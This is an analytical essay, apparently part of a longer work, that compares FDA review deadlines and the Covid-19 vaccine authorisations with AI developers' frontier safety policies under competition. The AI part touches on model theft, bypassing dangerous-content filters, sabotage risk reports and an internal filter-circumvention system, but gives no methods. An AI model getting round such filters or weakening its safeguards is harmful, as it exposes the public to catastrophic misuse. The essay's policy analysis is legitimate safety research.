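The Food and Drug Administration, whose approval of a misleading label helped Purdue to sell OxyContin, has often faced the opposite complaint, that it keeps good medicines from patients for too long. Both criticisms can be right. Grabowski and Wang, in *Do Faster FDA Drug Reviews Adversely Affect Patient Safety?*, explain that approving a harmful drug is more visible and damages a regulator's reputation more than delaying a helpful one, so officials may be too cautious. Pressure for speed can correct this excess caution but also cause other problems.

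Since 1992 the FDA has taken fees from drug companies and accepted review deadlines in return. In 2020 it faced much stronger pressure for speed, when a president seeking re-election wanted a Covid-19 vaccine within months. Most of the safeguards held that year, but there is some evidence that the deadlines have made reviews worse.

### Fees in exchange for deadlines

By the late 1980s the FDA took about two and a half years to review a typical new drug. AIDS activists demanded faster access to treatments, and companies were losing sales as review used up their patent time. The agency had too few reviewers, and Congress had been unwilling to pay for more. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made companies pay for them through fees. By 2004 the fee for one application was $573,500.

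In return, the FDA agreed to finish 90% of its reviews on time. It has six months to review priority drugs, which promise a significant advance on existing treatments. For other drugs, it had twelve months at first and ten after 1997. The agency only has to reach a decision by the deadline, so it can meet it by rejecting a drug or asking for more evidence.

No law requires the FDA to meet the deadlines, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted. The pressure comes through the agency's budget, because Congress has to renew the fees every five years. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) explains that missing the targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars for staff. A missed deadline is obvious at once, but a poor decision may take years to come to light. Once a review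 is late, the agency has much less reason to hurry, because the drug can no longer count towards the target.

Drug reviews became faster, which was the law's main aim. The FDA hired more reviewers, and the average review time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to HealthDay's *FDA Approving, Recalling Drugs at a Faster Pace* (2002). For priority drugs, it fell from 20 months to six. Review times had already been falling, but Grabowski and Wang cite an estimate that the law caused about two-thirds of the decline between 1992 and 2002.

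Other work at the agency suffered. The FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing drugs and had to add them to the public money it already spent on reviews, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act*. It therefore could not use the fees to free public money for its other duties, which at first included monitoring drugs already on sale. GAO's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times* (2002) found that those duties received a smaller share of the budget, and that the law had contributed to heavier workloads, more resignations and less training among drug reviewers.

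### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The deadlines clearly affected the timing of FDA approvals. Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in its sixth month as in its fourth. Before 1992, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth. Approvals of standard drugs bunched in the twelfth month while the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth month once the deadline was ten.

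The effect on safety is more controversial. In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to leave the market later for safety reasons or to receive a new black-box warning, the most serious warning on an American label. FDA economists found errors in the data. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but replied that many were also missing from the agency's own records. He published corrected figures that July.

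According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had serious safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The original figures were 14% and 3%. The correction reduced the ratio from nearly 5:1 to 3:1. The revised percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings can change the result considerably.

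The 2012 study used a larger sample of 337 drugs from 1993 to 2007 and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. FDA economists objected again. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli said the data still contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. But a separate study of 222 drugs from 2001 to 2010, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), also found more safety problems among drugs approved near the deadline.

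Besides deciding whether to approve a drug, reviewers settle the dose, the warnings and who should not take it. Rushing the end of a review may cause harm by making these other decisions worse. Carpenter and colleagues looked at records of the FDA's advisory committees and suggest that the deadlines cut short the discussion of risks late in the review.

A less worrying explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so they may both reach the deadline more often and cause more trouble later. The adjustments for novelty and disease only partly account for this, because an application may have difficulties that reviewers notice but no database records.

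Regulators also rush when no money is at stake. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea made 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the ends of months and before national holidays. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia. Drugs approved in these busy periods were associated with more hospitalisations and deaths.

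None of these regulators has a formal year-end quota for approvals. Cohen and colleagues think officials want to finish pending work before the year ends. If so, user fees are not needed to explain why rushed reviews go wrong, though a deadline tied to fees gives reviewers another reason to rush.

### Did patients gain or lose?

A rush at the end of a review can be harmful even if quick reviews in general are not. In the 2017 study, drugs that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many later safety events as other drugs, perhaps because the FDA approves the clearest cases fastest. Grabowski and Wang counted reports of serious adverse events in the first years after launch for new drugs introduced between 1992 and 2002, and found no association with the length of the review after allowing for novelty and other factors.

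AHRQ's *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, however, describes a study by the economist Mary Olson that found this link. *Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) found that 26.7 of every 100 drugs approved after the 1992 law later received a new black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21.2 before it. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the deadlines from the effects of other changes, such as closer monitoring or more novel drugs.

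Even if the deadlines led to more approvals of dangerous drugs, patients may have gained overall from getting good drugs sooner. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew caused the loss of at most about 56,000.

That estimate of the harm was probably much too low, because it relied on voluntary reports of side effects, which miss most cases. It included 1,349 deaths from Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. Graham and colleagues (2005) used the records of a large Californian health plan to estimate that Vioxx had caused serious heart disease in 88,000 to 140,000 Americans. If 44% of these people died, as the researchers assumed, Vioxx alone caused the loss of more than 600,000 years of life,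 which would outweigh the whole estimated benefit of faster reviews. But nobody knows whether the FDA would have rejected Vioxx if it had taken longer, so it would be unfair to attribute all of these deaths to the deadlines.

The fees and deadlines probably weakened some reviews, and at first they also left less money for the monitoring that might have caught the mistakes. This failure was much narrower than the one in the mortgage market. Both safeguards belonged to the same agency, and there is little sign that the 1992 law weakened the companies' own testing, since the average number of patients in trials of approved drugs rose after it passed.

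### Aducanumab in 2021

Biogen, which made the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, the FDA and the agency's outside advisers all had a chance to check one another. Biogen stopped two large trials in March 2019 because early results suggested that the drug did not work. When more data came in, one trial showed a small benefit at the highest dose and the other showed none. FDA staff worked closely with Biogen on the new analysis and wrote a briefing document with the company for the advisers, although the agency's own statistician disagreed with the document's conclusion.

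In November 2020 the advisers considered whether the more favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes. The FDA approved aducanumab anyway on 7 June 2021, the day of its deadline. It judged that the drug was reasonably likely to help patients because it reduced amyloid, a protein that builds up in their brains. Three advisers resigned in protest.

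The deadline could not have forced the FDA to approve aducanumab, because the agency was free to refuse. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* links the user-fee laws to a more cooperative relationship between the agency and industry, which may have made the joint work with Biogen seem normal. However, patient groups had also campaigned hard for approval, and no other drug treated the underlying disease. Officials may simply have thought that desperate patients should have the choice.

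Biogen first charged $56,000 a year for aducanumab. Several large hospitals refused to give the drug, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage to people in clinical trials. Biogen sold very little of the drug and announced in 2024 that it would abandon it. The advisers had seen the problem first, but they could only make recommendations, while Medicare could refuse to pay.

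### Pressure for a vaccine before the election

In 2020 the FDA showed that it could give way to political pressure. In March it authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that President Trump had promoted as a treatment for Covid-19. It withdrew the authorisation in June, when evidence showed that the drug was unlikely to work. In August the agency authorised treatment with blood plasma from recovered patients. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, greatly overstated the benefit at a press conference with Trump and apologised the next day.

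The agency's handling of vaccines was different.

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 August | Trump accuses FDA officials of trying to delay vaccines until after the election |
| 8 September | Nine vaccine companies promise to wait for evidence from large trials |
| 6 October | The FDA publishes its rule on two months of follow-up |
| 3 November | Presidential election |
| 9 November | Pfizer and BioNTech announce their first results |
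| 20 November | They apply for emergency authorisation |
| 10 December | Outside advisers vote 17 to 4 in favour, with one abstention |
| 11 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine |

The October rule required vaccine makers to follow at least half of their trial participants for at least two months after the last dose. The FDA chose this period because serious reactions to vaccines usually appear within about six weeks. Pfizer and BioNTech had started their main trial at the end of July and gave two doses three weeks apart, so the rule made authorisation before the election practically impossible.

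The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks, then let it through after FDA officials included the same conditions in public briefing papers for an advisory meeting. Trump called the guidance a "political hit job". Peter Marks, who led the FDA's work on vaccines, had already said he would resign if the agency approved a vaccine that had not been shown to be safe and effective.

The nine companies promised to apply only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. The promise was not binding, and they gave up little by making it, because they expected the FDA to demand such a trial anyway. But it made it harder for any of them to accept an offer of early authorisation, and it gave each some assurance that its rivals would not accept one either. This partly addressed the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe.

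The companies also had a commercial reason to look careful. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said they would get vaccinated fell from 72% in May to 51% in September. Doubts about one vaccine could easily have spread to the others and to the companies' existing products.

The FDA published its own analysis of the trial data before the advisers met, and anyone could watch the meeting online. In the Pfizer and BioNTech trial of about 44,000 people, 162 people given a placebo had developed Covid-19, compared with eight given the vaccine. The *Washington Post* reported that the White House chief of staff told Hahn on 11 December to authorise the vaccine that day or resign. Hahn disputed this, but even if the report was accurate, the threat came after the evidence was public and the advisers had voted, so it could change the timing by only a day or so.

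### How public money lowered the cost of waiting

A company normally expands production only when it has good reason to expect approval, because it would lose its investment if the trial failed. Patients therefore wait for the trial, the review and the expansion of production in turn. That gives everyone a reason to shorten the trial, which is usually the longest of the three.

Operation Warp Speed, the US government's vaccine programme, paid for much of this work to happen at the same time. It financed factories and doses for several vaccines before anyone knew whether they worked, so the public would lose the money if a vaccine failed. The government also ordered doses in advance, including 100 million from Pfizer for $1.95 billion. It would pay Pfizer only if the FDA authorised the vaccine and the company delivered the doses. Moderna received public money for development as well as an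 order for 100 million doses.

Suppose a trial needs another month of follow-up and production takes four months to build up. If production starts only after approval, the extra month delays every dose by a month. If the factories are already running, they stockpile doses during that month, and many people get theirs almost as soon as they would have without the wait.

The advance orders also made finishing first less important. Each company had a buyer even if a rival finished a few weeks earlier, so it had less to gain from applying with weak evidence. Under its contract, Pfizer bore the risk of failure, which gave it a reason to run a convincing trial.

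Waiting still put lives at risk, because more than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 in early December. Britain authorised the same vaccine nine days before the United States did. Some economists argued that the FDA should have moved faster, at least for the oldest people. Their case looks stronger now than it did in October, when nobody knew how well the vaccine worked.

### Immunity from lawsuits and the Johnson & Johnson pause

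Lawsuits, one of the usual safeguards, were largely unavailable for Covid-19 vaccines. In March 2020 the health secretary used a 2005 law on public health emergencies to bar people from suing the makers for injuries, except in cases of wilful misconduct. People with serious injuries could apply to a government compensation fund, which has paid very few claims.

The government gave this protection so that fear of lawsuits would not keep companies from making vaccines quickly. The need for speed that put pressure on the FDA had therefore already removed most of a commercial safeguard, the threat of lawsuits. That threat might have added little, since the companies still had their reputations to protect and could not sell a vaccine without authorisation. But its absence might have mattered a great deal if the FDA had given in to the pressure.

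Monitoring after authorisation caught a problem that the trials had been too small to measure. The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in February 2021. On 13 April the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a pause because six women had developed a rare kind of blood clot after vaccination, and one of them had died. Nearly seven million people had received the vaccine by then, so the rate was less than one known case per million people vaccinated. One vaccinated man in the company's trial had developed a similar clot, but a single case could not show that the vaccine had caused it.

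The agencies lifted the pause ten days later and added a warning. They limited the vaccine's use as more cases appeared, and it left the American market in 2023. The pause may have made some people more reluctant to get vaccinated. The agencies could order the pause more easily because the country already had two other vaccines, so the vaccination campaign continued.

The open meetings were a less reliable safeguard under the next administration. In August 2021, before the FDA had finished its review, President Biden's health officials announced that booster doses would begin on 20 September. Two of the agency's most senior vaccine reviewers soon said they were leaving. The advisers then voted 16 to 2 against offering boosters to everyone aged 16 and over, and supported them only for older people and others at high risk. In November the FDA authorised boosters for all adults without calling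 another meeting of the advisers.

### Why the vaccine reviews held up better

The 1992 deadlines put pressure on the FDA to judge evidence quickly. In 2020, public money instead reduced the financial cost of delay for the companies producing the evidence. The FDA also published its standard before any company had results, so it could not easily lower the standard later for a favoured product. By contrast, a reviewer under the user-fee system who has doubts in the last week before a deadline must weigh them in private against a target that Congress and the industry are watching.

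Attention mattered too, because millions of people followed the vaccine decisions and the FDA could put its best staff on a few products, which it cannot do for every new drug. Under the same president, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine without a large trial, a standard published in advance or a public advisory meeting. That contrast is some of the best evidence that these arrangements made a difference, although the vaccine companies also had far more to lose from a scandal than the sellers of an old malaria drug.

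The vaccines' success is weaker evidence that the safeguards worked. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines were about 95% effective, and they would have been just as effective if the FDA had authorised them in October without proper checks. Chance also helped, because so many people were catching the virus that the trials produced clear results within months. Nobody found out what the agency or the companies would have done with a vaccine that was only slightly better than the minimum standard.

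The two records are also hard to compare. It took hundreds of drugs to detect the apparent effect of deadlines, and most drugs approved near a deadline caused no serious trouble. A handful of vaccines is too few to show an effect of that size.

### Staff cuts and vouchers since 2025

The FDA is again short of staff. In 2025 the Trump administration laid off thousands of its employees, and many others retired early or left. The administration said it would spare drug reviewers, but reviewers depend on support staff and experienced managers. In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs, and companies were finding it harder to deal with (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It also had no confirmed commissioner.

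The agency promised its fastest reviews yet while it was losing staff. In June 2025 Marty Makary, then commissioner, announced vouchers that would cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months. To qualify, a drug had to serve one of several national priorities, which came to include lower prices and production in the United States. These aims may be worthwhile, but they have nothing to do with whether a drug is safe or how long it takes to check. These criteria also let the government offer a company a quick review as part of a bargain.

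Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, said the timeline was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry conference. His objection carries some weight because he used to run these reviews. Supporters could answer that much of a normal review is waiting time, and that the voucher scheme let companies submit their data in stages and talk to reviewers more often. RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA's CNPV program* reported that companies proposed improvements at a public hearing, while several other speakers criticised the whole idea.

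McGovern (2026) reported in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers, but none after Makary left in May 2026. Liu (2026) reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the agency had quietly shelved the pilot program. The health department says the program is continuing.

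There is no good evidence yet on whether these reviews were less safe, and the scheme may never provide any. If the rates in Carpenter's corrected study applied to 22 drugs, about one would run into serious safety problems after normal reviews and about three after rushed ones. Chance could easily produce that difference, and many of the problems would take years to appear. The 1992 law combined faster reviews with money for more reviewers, whereas the vouchers were introduced as reviewers and their colleagues were leaving the FDA.

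## AI developers' safety policies under competition

A drug company needs FDA approval before it can sell a new medicine, but AI developers have mostly decided for themselves whether a new model is safe enough to release. Many have published the rules they intend to follow in frontier safety policies, which set out the risks a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted something similar.

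These policies are technical safeguards because they govern a company's own testing and engineering. The effect of competition on them is unusually easy to trace, since several developers have written down what they may do if a rival is less careful.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most of these policies rely on if-then commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. The safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and better security against theft, because a thief could remove the model's safety training at little cost. The company tests for the capability while it develops a model. If the model has the capability and the safeguards are not ready, the company holds the model back.

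In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but add little to what people can already find. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, meaning something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to be able to protect it from theft by criminals and other non-state actors. Before releasing one, it had to show that experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model and failed.

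Anthropic also tried to avoid crossing a threshold by accident. It measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that would produce a given model without any improvement in methods. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, with tests designed to give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level. If danger began at 60 units, the warning would come at 10. A model at 9 units would pass, but would reach only 36 by the next test. Anthropic (2026) records that a year later the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that nobody yet knew how to predict such margins with confidence. The company dropped the sixfold figure.

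An if-then commitment is useful because a company makes it before it has a finished model to sell. The FDA did something similar in 2020 when it published its standard for Covid-19 vaccines before any company had results. Unlike the vaccine makers, however, an AI developer can rewrite the standard it has to meet, because that standard is its own policy.

### The promise to pause

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause the development of more capable models, or delay their release, whenever it could not meet its own safety rules in time. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

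Under its safety policy, Anthropic would judge its models against a world without other advanced AI systems, so that a rival's dangerous model could not make Anthropic's own look acceptable by comparison. Anthropic said this was needed to avoid a "race to the bottom". It could loosen its rules substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

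In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception. In a footnote to the May 2025 version of its policy, it said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Its reasoning was that its own model would then add little to the risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in persuading the US government to act.

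This argument makes sense for one company but causes problems when several use it. Suppose five developers have models that could help a terrorist, and one of the models has no filters. The terrorist will use that one, so the other four developers could remove their filters without adding much risk. But once they have, adding filters to the first model no longer helps, because the other four will answer the same questions.

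| Version of Anthropic's policy | Date | What it provides on pausing and competitors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | A pause whenever safeguards are not ready, except in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Safeguards may fall if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | No general promise to pause; the strictest measures become recommendations for the industry |
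| 3.1 | April 2026 | Anthropic may still choose to pause in cases the policy does not cover |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | The same position on pausing, with a new definition of the threshold for automated AI research |

Exceptions of this kind were part of the original idea. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggested one when it introduced scaling policies in 2023. Holden Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR and later led the writing of version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. Under METR's proposal, a developer that went ahead because of its rivals would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

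### Version 3.0

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. It separately recommends what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations on its own. Security strong enough to stop theft by governments is now among the recommendations.

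Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until it can too. Neither promise covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is when the temptation to skimp on safety is likely to be strongest.

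In the post introducing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. One was that the tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

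Another reason was the political climate. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly and begun to put more weight on competitiveness and economic growth. People who developed the idea of scaling policies had never expected voluntary rules to be enough. Paul Christiano argued in a 2023 post, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, that such policies would make effective regulation easier to introduce.

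Anthropic also concluded that a single company could not meet the requirements for the most capable models on its own. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

### Did competition cause the change?

Anthropic had set its own safeguards partly because it expected governments and rivals to join in, and their failure to do so was among its reasons for lowering its ambitions. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no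 AI company could slow down alone without regulation.

The promises about competitors are stronger evidence than these interviews. If Anthropic builds a very capable model while it has a clear lead, it must delay until it can show that the risk is contained, but it has no such obligation if it builds the same model in a close race with a careless rival. The model is equally dangerous in both cases, so only the competition can account for the difference.

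This was partly a cascade, since regulation was weak and Anthropic, which had counted on it, then relaxed its own rules. But if Anthropic is right that governments held back because they were worried about competitiveness with other countries, then the race to build AI weakened both regulation and Anthropic's own rules, since Anthropic feared losing to other companies.

Karnofsky says instead that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix flaws in the policy's design, and that he had been pushing for it for about a year. He had also known for some time that sufficient regulation was unlikely, so the political climate does not explain the timing well. In his account, the old policy worked when its goals were within reach. For example, it got many busy departments to cooperate on blocking dangerous biological questions. But the requirements for the next levels were so far out of reach that staff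 could only pursue long shots, or improve security gradually and hope the threshold was far away.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force it to pause. This may have mattered by early 2026. One threshold was a model that could do all the work of a junior researcher at Anthropic. If a model reached it, Anthropic would have to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that its newest model had not reached this threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic still had some of the same work to do, because it had already promised to publish reports on the danger of sabotage by its strongest models.

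Unclear tests made the thresholds hard to apply, which would be a problem even for a company without rivals. This supports the view that ignorance weakens AI safeguards independently of competition. However, a company without rivals could respond by waiting, and competition made waiting look pointless. Karnofsky rejects a long pause partly because he does not think other developers would stop too.

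Anthropic also weakened the promise because of a competitive problem it expected but had not yet faced. It wrote in the new policy that no careful developer had so far been forced to stop while careless ones pulled ahead, but that this looked likely enough to plan for.

### What Anthropic kept and what it gave up

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0, mostly because Anthropic had dropped the promise to pause, which they think makes the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the promise would have damaged Anthropic's reputation, and keeping it would have shown others that the company took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Admitting a high risk in a report while defending the model's release is unlikely to have the same effect.

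Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change to its safety policy as an excuse. Many modelled their own policies on Anthropic's and could weaken them without adding anything in return. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes its own argument about collective action. They also think it could have promised a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals.

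They viewed the change more favourably after reading it closely. Anthropic had weakened its commitments to stronger future measures but had not lowered any existing protection. It promised to make a significant effort to match any rival that found a better safeguard at a similar cost. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, because an exception for competitors made the old promise conditional. On balance, they would rather a company be honest about what it can do than make a promise it would not keep.

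Anthropic kept its existing protections in version 3.0, which is an important point in its favour, but it had made one of them easier to achieve the year before. In May 2025, the month it first applied level 3 protections, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that criminals were more likely to misuse one by getting around its filters. Karnofsky later wrote that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

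Critics were angrier about trust than about any particular safeguard. According to the post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. Karnofsky had already answered this kind of criticism by pointing out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, but he accepted that the company was responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself.

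In place of the old promises, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap and, every three to six months, a Risk Report. It has kept this up so far. The August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models as well as public ones. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around Anthropic's biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met this goal in October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic chooses the goals, can change them, and grades its own progress.

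The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised on 8 July, does not restore the promise to pause. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where it has not committed to do so. Earlier revisions gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to represent the public interest in the company, the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. The July revision requires the complete reports to go to at least 200 staff, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Anthropic said that some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company.

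### A threshold crossed in November 2026

The policy change soon had practical consequences. On 10 November 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for automated AI research, which a developer meets roughly when AI doubles the pace of AI progress. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the company based this decision on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

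Karnofsky says people generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at a threshold like this one. He saw no plausible way to achieve that within two years without pausing, potentially for several years, or limiting the models' use to much the same effect. Under the current policy, Anthropic instead plans to log all its critical development work, search the logs for threats, carry out ambitious security research and test its models' behaviour systematically. The comparison is inexact because the company has redefined the threshold several times. Still, a commitment about a distant future would have become very hard to keep within nine months of Anthropic dropping it.

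Outsiders cannot easily check the decision. METR read the full August Risk Report and thought the public version understated how much progress had sped up. Anthropic had put the increase at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the company's private figures that it was 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July. Anthropic has also withheld some of its forecasts, saying that it removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable safety concern as well as a commercial one, but either way competition has left the public with less information about the risk.

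### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main rivals have similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that it could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had actually changed, then announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer.

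The last condition limits the damage because OpenAI could not lower its safeguards to its rival's level, though it could come close. If every company only had to be a little safer than the least careful one, a single reckless developer would largely determine how safe the others had to be.

Two months earlier, Google DeepMind had argued in its Frontier Safety Framework that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them. It presented these safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic made much the same distinction in version 3.0 of its policy a year later.

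All three companies therefore added clauses about competitors to their safety policies between October 2024 and April 2025. This looks like one pressure acting on several firms, although they could also have copied each other or METR's original suggestion. A shared design is also a coupling factor. Under clauses like these, one company's decision to lower its safeguards can permit the others to lower theirs.

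### Shorter tests and late safety documents

A company can also keep its policy unchanged but weaken its safeguards by allowing less time to carry them out. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to check its newest models, when it had previously given them several months. One person who had tested GPT-4, the company's main model of 2023, said they had been given six months. People who knew about the tests blamed the pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI said that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

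OpenAI's answer may be partly right, since the FDA's quick reviews were not always bad either. But some dangerous abilities take time to find, and testers who get a model a few days before release have little chance of delaying it.

Anthropic's own testing schedule caused a milder problem. The company originally tested its models every three months, and found that this led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step, so they could have missed dangerous abilities. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months. Deadlines can lead to rushed work even without a competitor, as when officials hurry to approve drugs before the end of the year.

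When developers release an important model, they usually publish a document describing its abilities, safety tests and remaining risks. Google published this document for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, about three weeks after the first release in March 2025, which it called experimental. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without such a document, saying that it was not a frontier model. In both cases, outsiders could not check the test results for problems before people began using the model, though this does not prove that either company skipped the tests.

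### Staff who object

Employees often know about a problem before anyone else, so their freedom to speak is an important cultural safeguard. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which in some cases were worth most of what they owned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the terms. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released most former employees from their agreements.

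The same month, Jan Leike resigned as one of the leaders of OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI. He wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. His statement is direct evidence that commercial pressure affected a technical safeguard by limiting the computing power researchers need to test methods on large models, but it gives only one side of a dispute between Leike and the company's leaders.

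In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, mostly from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, several of them anonymously. The letter argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they cover illegal acts and many AI risks were not yet subject to any law. It asked companies to allow criticism and to set up ways to report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts.

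Under its safety policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Version 3.0 of the policy kept both commitments but weakened others.

OpenAI's exit terms are weak evidence that competition affected the cultural safeguard, because companies in many industries try to silence former employees and may do so simply to protect their reputations. The stronger evidence is that people inside the company said the rush to release products was crowding out safety work. Their norms seem to have held up better than their influence over decisions. Bowen's warnings at Citigroup before 2008 similarly had little influence on decisions there.

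### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that commercial competition can make companies less careful, but argues that it can also make them more careful. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and competition then pushes others to adopt it.

Amodei's main example is hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect.

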